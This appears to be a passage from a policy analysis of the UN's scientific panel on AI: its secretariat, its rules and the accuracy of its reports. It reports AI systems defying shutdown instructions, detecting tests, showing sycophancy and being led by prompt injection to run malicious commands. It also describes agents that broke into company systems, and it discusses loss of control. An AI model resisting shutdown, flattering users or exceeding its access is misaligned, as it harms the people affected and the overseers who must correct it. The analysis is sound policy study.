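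Even a panel with no financial ties to industry would depend on industry for evidence. Ressa told reporters in July that developers can see how AI systems behave in the real world, and that everyone else gets what developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that the Panel recognizes this problem but criticize it for using developers' evidence without saying how it corrects for the source.

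### The UN

Governments wanted the UN to give the Panel administrative and logistical help but stay out of its procedures and reports. According to Oweke, they hoped to draw on the UN's inter-agency working group on AI, which brings together UN bodies with a mandate in the field, rather than leave the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

According to the Panel's FAQ, however, that same office and its head, Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Gill, coordinate the secretariat. The secretariat also includes staff from the ITU and UNESCO and can draw on other parts of the UN. This is a compromise in form, since the office does not run the secretariat alone, but the office still has the leading role that governments had been unwilling to give it.

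The secretariat's tasks also go further than Oweke's account of what governments intended, because they include "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". The Panel probably needs such help, since its 40 members work part-time and most are new to the UN. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, but someone who prepares a first draft or a list of studies can still influence the result. It would therefore help to know what support the members have requested.

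The three bodies in the secretariat also reviewed the candidates for the Panel, so they helped choose the experts they now support. Each also has its own interest in AI policy. This does not make the members loyal to those bodies, but it does mean that the Panel is more closely tied to the UN than the lack of UN review of its findings would suggest.

Tucker and colleagues propose a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat, because the office serving as secretariat has its own policy mandate. They also want donors to pay into a pooled or ring-fenced fund, so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular report. A firewall would cost little, but replacing voluntary donations with regular UN funding would be harder because, as Guterres complained on the day of the report's release, member states do not always pay their contributions in full or on time.

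Guterres introduced the report that day and left before the Co-Chairs presented it, citing respect for their independence. But he had already drawn his own lesson from it, that governments should not wait to act. The Panel cannot stop the UN's leaders from using its findings to argue for policies they favour, and governments that dislike those policies may come to see the Panel as part of the campaign for them.

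### Rules the Panel must write itself

At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary sets the rules for handling conflicts of interest, preparing reports and settling disagreements, and a smaller bureau applies them. Resolution 79/325 contains no such rules, so in Oweke's reading it leaves the two Co-Chairs and up to three Vice-Chairs to both write and apply them.

This protects the Panel from governments that might use procedure to control it. But it also means that some of the people the rules are supposed to restrain are the ones who make them, and no outside body can hear a complaint. Disclosure, for example, only helps if somebody decides whether a member should step aside.

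Thematic briefs make the question of recusal more pressing. Oweke notes that they get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the first one examined an incident at OpenAI. Microsoft, which employs one of the Panel's members, has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. A recusal rule would determine whether someone in that position may work on such a brief.

The Co-Chairs have publicly explained some of their practices, including the final sign-off. Ressa added that members can record that they cannsupport particular wording, and that this dissent "stays visible". It may be visible inside the Panel, but the July report presents only a broad consensus. Neither the Co-Chairs' June briefing nor the FAQ specifies who reviews the disclosures, when a member must withdraw, or how the Panel weighs conflicting studies.

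In their spoken replies in June, the Co-Chairs did not answer Britain's question about whether the Panel would publish its methodology. On 8 July Tucker and colleagues were still calling for the Panel to publish it, set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee, adopt recusal rules, and explain how it handles minority positions. Oweke expects the choices the Panel makes before its first annual report, due by May 2027, to decide whether governments treat it as an authority.

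Some openness would conflict with the safeguards the Panel already has. Tucker and colleagues want it to publish meeting summaries and records of its deliberations, while Ressa counts confidentiality as a protection against interference. Outsiders need to see the deliberations to check them, but a member whose employer or government dislikes a finding can defend it more freely in private. Publishing the arguments on each side of a dispute without names would meet much of the demand for openness and still protect the people who made them. Publishing the rules and the donors' terms would not reveal who argued for what, so confidentiality is no reason to withhold them.

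## Are the Panel's assessments sound and useful?

The Panel has published two assessments, a preliminary report in July 2026 and a thematic brief in September. On the whole, both summarize existing research fairly, and their critics object more to the emphasis than to the facts. But in the July report, the executive summary garbles some figures, the pages on cybersecurity rely on companies' own claims, and the Panel sometimes gives policy advice that its mandate rules out.

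### What the July report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines AI systems as machine systems that, "broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". They infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, decisions or actions. Most of the report concerns general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. The Panel distinguishes it from task-specific AI, which does one job, such as reading eye scans, and is easier to test and regulate. The findings fall into seven domains:

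| Domain | Main finding | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | Progress has not slowed and may be speeding up | The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Task-specific tools bring measurable gains under the right local conditions | An assistant in a national health app triaged patients with 93% accuracy, against 85% for a foreign rival |
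| Economy | Gains in single tasks may not add up to growth, and it is unclear who will benefit | Forecasts range from under 1% more productivity in ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation |
| Security and environment | AI agents create new targets for attackers | Attackers tricked coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Companies' design choices determine how persuasive AI is | Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive |
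| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Use of chatbots for mental health is far ahead of the safety evidence | At least 24% of US adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship |
| Governance | Rules and standards are fragmented, and few come with a measure of their effect | The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument |

Many of the benefits depend on people and institutions that were ready to use the technology. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and saved thousands from blindness because a care network already existed to treat them. The design of a tool also matters. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results on practice maths problems by 48 percent, and a tutor that gave guided hints improved them by 127 percent. In a later test, students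 who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, and the guided hints reduced this harm.

The Panel also documents how few people shape the technology. Private firms produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025, and the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. Most of the world's 7,000 languages get little attention from developers. Machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language that 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

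Some of the gravest warnings concern AI agents. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested. According to the Panel, no one has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

The Panel is frank about what it doesn't know. It cannot say whether AI will speed up economic growth or how it will affect employment. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but the Panel cannot tell how large the risk is. It also lacks standardized data on AI's energy and water use. It doesn't have good evidence on whether governance instruments work or how millions of conversations with chatbots affect society. These gaps include much of what finance, labour and environment ministers would most want to know.

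### Evidence that arrives too late

The Panel argues that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because they need evidence to make good decisions about AI but may get it too late to act. Research lags partly because AI changes quickly and is hard to measure. Models may have memorized the answers to public tests, and they now score almost perfectly on many of them. Developers also know far more about their systems than anyone else does. The Panel describes partial remedies, including harder tests in realistic settings, study of what happens inside models, and monitoring after release.

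The dilemma is real, but a government can't decide when to act from that alone. Acting early on poor evidence can also do harm, for example by blocking a useful medical tool. The decision depends largely on whether the government could undo the damage later, as it could with a bad rule on AI in schools but not with a pandemic. The Panel notes that some mistakes with AI are irreversible, but its argument would be more useful if it sorted the risks by whether they can be reversed.

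One of the figures in the Panel's July report is already out of date. The report cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. A chart in the report, using data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, shows a doubling time of 6.6 months at first and 4.6 months from October 2024. In November 2026, METR reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" that the doubling time was now about 3.6 months.

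Both figures describe what METR calls a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had added new and harder tasks by November, but the difference is large. At the July chart's faster rate, an eight-hour time horizon would grow about sixfold in a year, to 49 hours. At the November rate, it would grow about tenfold, to 81 hours.

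The Panel's July range for how fast the time horizon doubles still fits the recent past. The horizon grew from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every 4.2 months. But the seven-month end of the range is too slow for governments to plan around. The Panel also wrote that agents would "soon" complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. Less than five months later, the horizon was already up to 27 hours, or more than three working days.

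The figure's meaning also changed in news coverage. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that AI's "task complexity" was doubling every four to seven months, which sounds like a claim about all of AI's abilities. The Panel's chart caption probably contributed to this, since it describes the time horizon as a measure of complexity and doesn't mention the 50 percent success rate.

### Accuracy and disagreement

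Some statements in the executive summary don't match the chapters behind it. According to the summary, "over 60%" of jobs in 2018 were new compared to 1945. The chapter on the economy gives the share as roughly 60 percent, compares 2018 with 1940, and limits the claim to the United States. The summary also attributes a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery to automated laboratories, but the underlying finding is a tenfold increase in the data they produce.

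None of these slips changes a main conclusion, and they are unsurprising in a report the members wrote in under four months. But many governments will read only the summary. The summary is available in all six official UN languages, while the full report is available only in English and French, according to the Panel's web page, "Independent International Scientific Panel on AI".

The choice of sources is a more serious problem in the pages on cybersecurity. These pages describe how Anthropic's Mythos model found software flaws that had survived decades of human review. Flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* objects that the evidence comes from Anthropic and from Mozilla, a company that used the model. This is correct, and the Panel itself warned twenty pages earlier that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Mozilla's figures deserve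 more weight than Anthropic's because its engineers had to fix the flaws. They made 423 security fixes to Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. (The Panel calls this a 1,000 percent increase, but it is at least 1,300 percent.) Still, the Panel should say when a company is describing its own product.

The Panel says that its job is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but it does so unevenly. Its economics chapter does this best, setting out the competing forecasts and explaining that experts differ mainly over how labour markets will absorb AI, not over whether AI will advance. In the chapter on AI science, the Panel writes that the field is advancing towards "ultimately, self-improving systems" without citing a source or an opposing view. The forecast may well be right, since AI developers reportedly already use AI to generate 75 percent of their new code.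 But readers cannot tell how many of the 40 members share it, or how confident they are. Unlike the IPCC, the Panel does not grade its confidence in its main findings.

The Panel also breaks its rule against policy advice in several places. It writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" and calls for regulation to shift from online content to the systems that spread it. It also describes a UN-based platform as a "promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. Many people would agree with these suggestions, but including them makes it easier for governments that distrust the UN's role in AI to dismiss the Panel's evidence as advocacy.

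### The brief on the OpenAI incident

The Panel was more careful about advice in September, when its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* presented practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options rather than recommendations. The paper came after AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems between May and July 2026 without a human directing the individual steps.

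Bengio said in the Panel's press release that researchers had warned of three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: an AI system has a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its environment allows it to. He said all three were present in this incident.

The Panel defines loss of control as people having no reliable way to steer, limit or stop an AI system that acts on its own. People did stop these agents, so the incident shows that the three conditions can occur together without leading to a lasting loss of control. The Panel infers only that stopping these agents does not prove people could stop more capable ones, because greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and hide what they do. It does not predict severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing, but it also does not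 treat that uncertainty as a reason to expect AI to stay controllable.

This is a reasonable reading of one incident. The press release goes further, claiming that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It also concedes that the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were neglected. If better security would have prevented the breach, the incident alone cannot show that traditional safeguards no longer work.

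The Panel had to rely on disclosures by the two companies and an investigation by METR, along with wider research. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organization GovAI, says the investigations of such incidents were limited and voluntary and left important questions unanswered. Californian officials decided that this incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The Panel cannot demand records, so any future brief on an incident will have the same problem.

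### Machines or the companies behind them

The main criticism of both publications is that the Panel describes AI as if nobody had made it. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the Panel's definition with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that people design. Its 2023 revision dropped both. The EU restored the word "designed" in 2024, but the Panel left it out again and does not mention objectives. Salvaggio fears that governments without their own experts will adopt this view and overlook the companies responsible for harm.

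Salvaggio is right about the definition, and some of the Panel's other wording has the same flaw. The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", or exaggerated flattery, to prolong conversations, although companies trained those chatbots and decided to release them. But Salvaggio goes too far in saying that the people responsible are "effectively absent" from the report. The Panel writes that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms" and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". It also discusses several limits of benchmarks directly after presenting the scores, though Salvaggio accuses it of ignoring them.

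Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make a similar case against the brief. They argue that OpenAI's system "did exactly what it was built to do", because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when developers give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforce few rules. They would call this corporate misconduct and rely on liability law to deter it.

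The brief covers more of this than Tucker and colleagues' headline suggests. In the passages they quote, the Panel says that the agents' behaviour results from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". It also discusses making companies pay for damage through civil liability and insurance, but warns that courts may struggle to establish causation and reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for one company to cover. Tucker and colleagues' criticism of the Panel's language is stronger. The Panel says that words like "goal" and "cheat" do not imply a humanlike mind, but it also writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit their group. That phrase attributes a motive to the agents, and their written reasoning is weak evidence of one. The Panel itself cautioned in July that such reasoning may not be faithful.

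The two explanations are compatible. The Panel uses "misalignment" to mean shortcuts that nobody intended, and a company can be liable for failing to prevent them. The disagreement is about what would prevent the next incident. Tucker and colleagues think it takes careful engineering, with liability as the incentive. The Panel doubts that engineering will be enough once agents can understand safeguards and plan around them. If the Panel is right, liability would still be useful because it would give companies a reason to hold back systems they cannot control, but it would not provide a way to control them.

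### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

Governments already had a scientific assessment of AI before the Panel existed. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a series of reports. One of them, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), presents the work of more than 100 experts on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Bengio chairs the series, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. The secretariat is British, according to the 2026 report's contributor list.

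The overlap is greatest on safety. The Panel credits the Safety Report with the concept of the evidence dilemma, and cites it on alignment, independent testing and the weakness of current governance instruments. Both also focus on agents. Bengio named their rapid rise as a key emerging risk when discussing the Safety Report in February, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The thematic briefs also have a precedent in the interim update that the Safety Report's team published in October 2025 because the field was moving too fast for one report a year, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

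The United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on AI Deception* also warns that deception by AI can lead to loss of control. Its resources include the first Safety Report and a 2024 survey of AI deception that the Panel cites too. A government that finds the same warning in the brief, the Safety Report and the Panel's work may think that three groups reached it separately, when they drew partly on the same studies.

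The Panel adds more on subjects other than safety. It covers AI's benefits and task-specific tools, as well as topics such as farming, schools and neglected languages. It also has a broader political base than the Safety Report, because the whole General Assembly created it by consensus. The Safety Report could examine the most advanced models in depth, while the Panel draws on that work and concentrates on AI's effects around the world. So far the Panel has done some of both, and its first brief was on the subject where another report was least needed.

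### Value to governments

Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models. Without a public assessment, their officials have to rely on companies, foreign governments or the press. According to Mila, the Co-Chairs offered the July report as a common baseline for all these countries. Governments can use the same facts even if they disagree about policy. A small ministry can also ask a company better questions if it knows, for instance, that models may behave differently during tests.

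Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, said in a UN press release that the report had put the realities of AI on the record, "independently verified". But the Panel only reviews existing research, so it verified very little itself. To check a company's claims, governments still need their own laboratories and evaluators, or access to someone else's.

Sceptics can also argue that information is not the main thing governments lack. The Panel itself reports that the capacity to act on existing evidence is uneven, and its findings are not binding. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global* describes the UN as at most a "springboard" for enforceable rules, partly through the information it gives national governments. Governments would still have to write and enforce those rules.

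The Panel's evidence is also thinnest for many of the countries that need it most. Economic research on AI concentrates on the United States, Europe, large firms and formal jobs, and the Panel warns that policy based on it may not work where two thirds of the world's workers live. A labour ministry in East Africa would learn little about its own workers. The Panel offers more on health, including results that a health ministry in the region could use now. Health workers in Rwanda responded well to an AI application that translates to and from Kinyarwanda, and studies in Kenya found that similar support in English improved outcomes.
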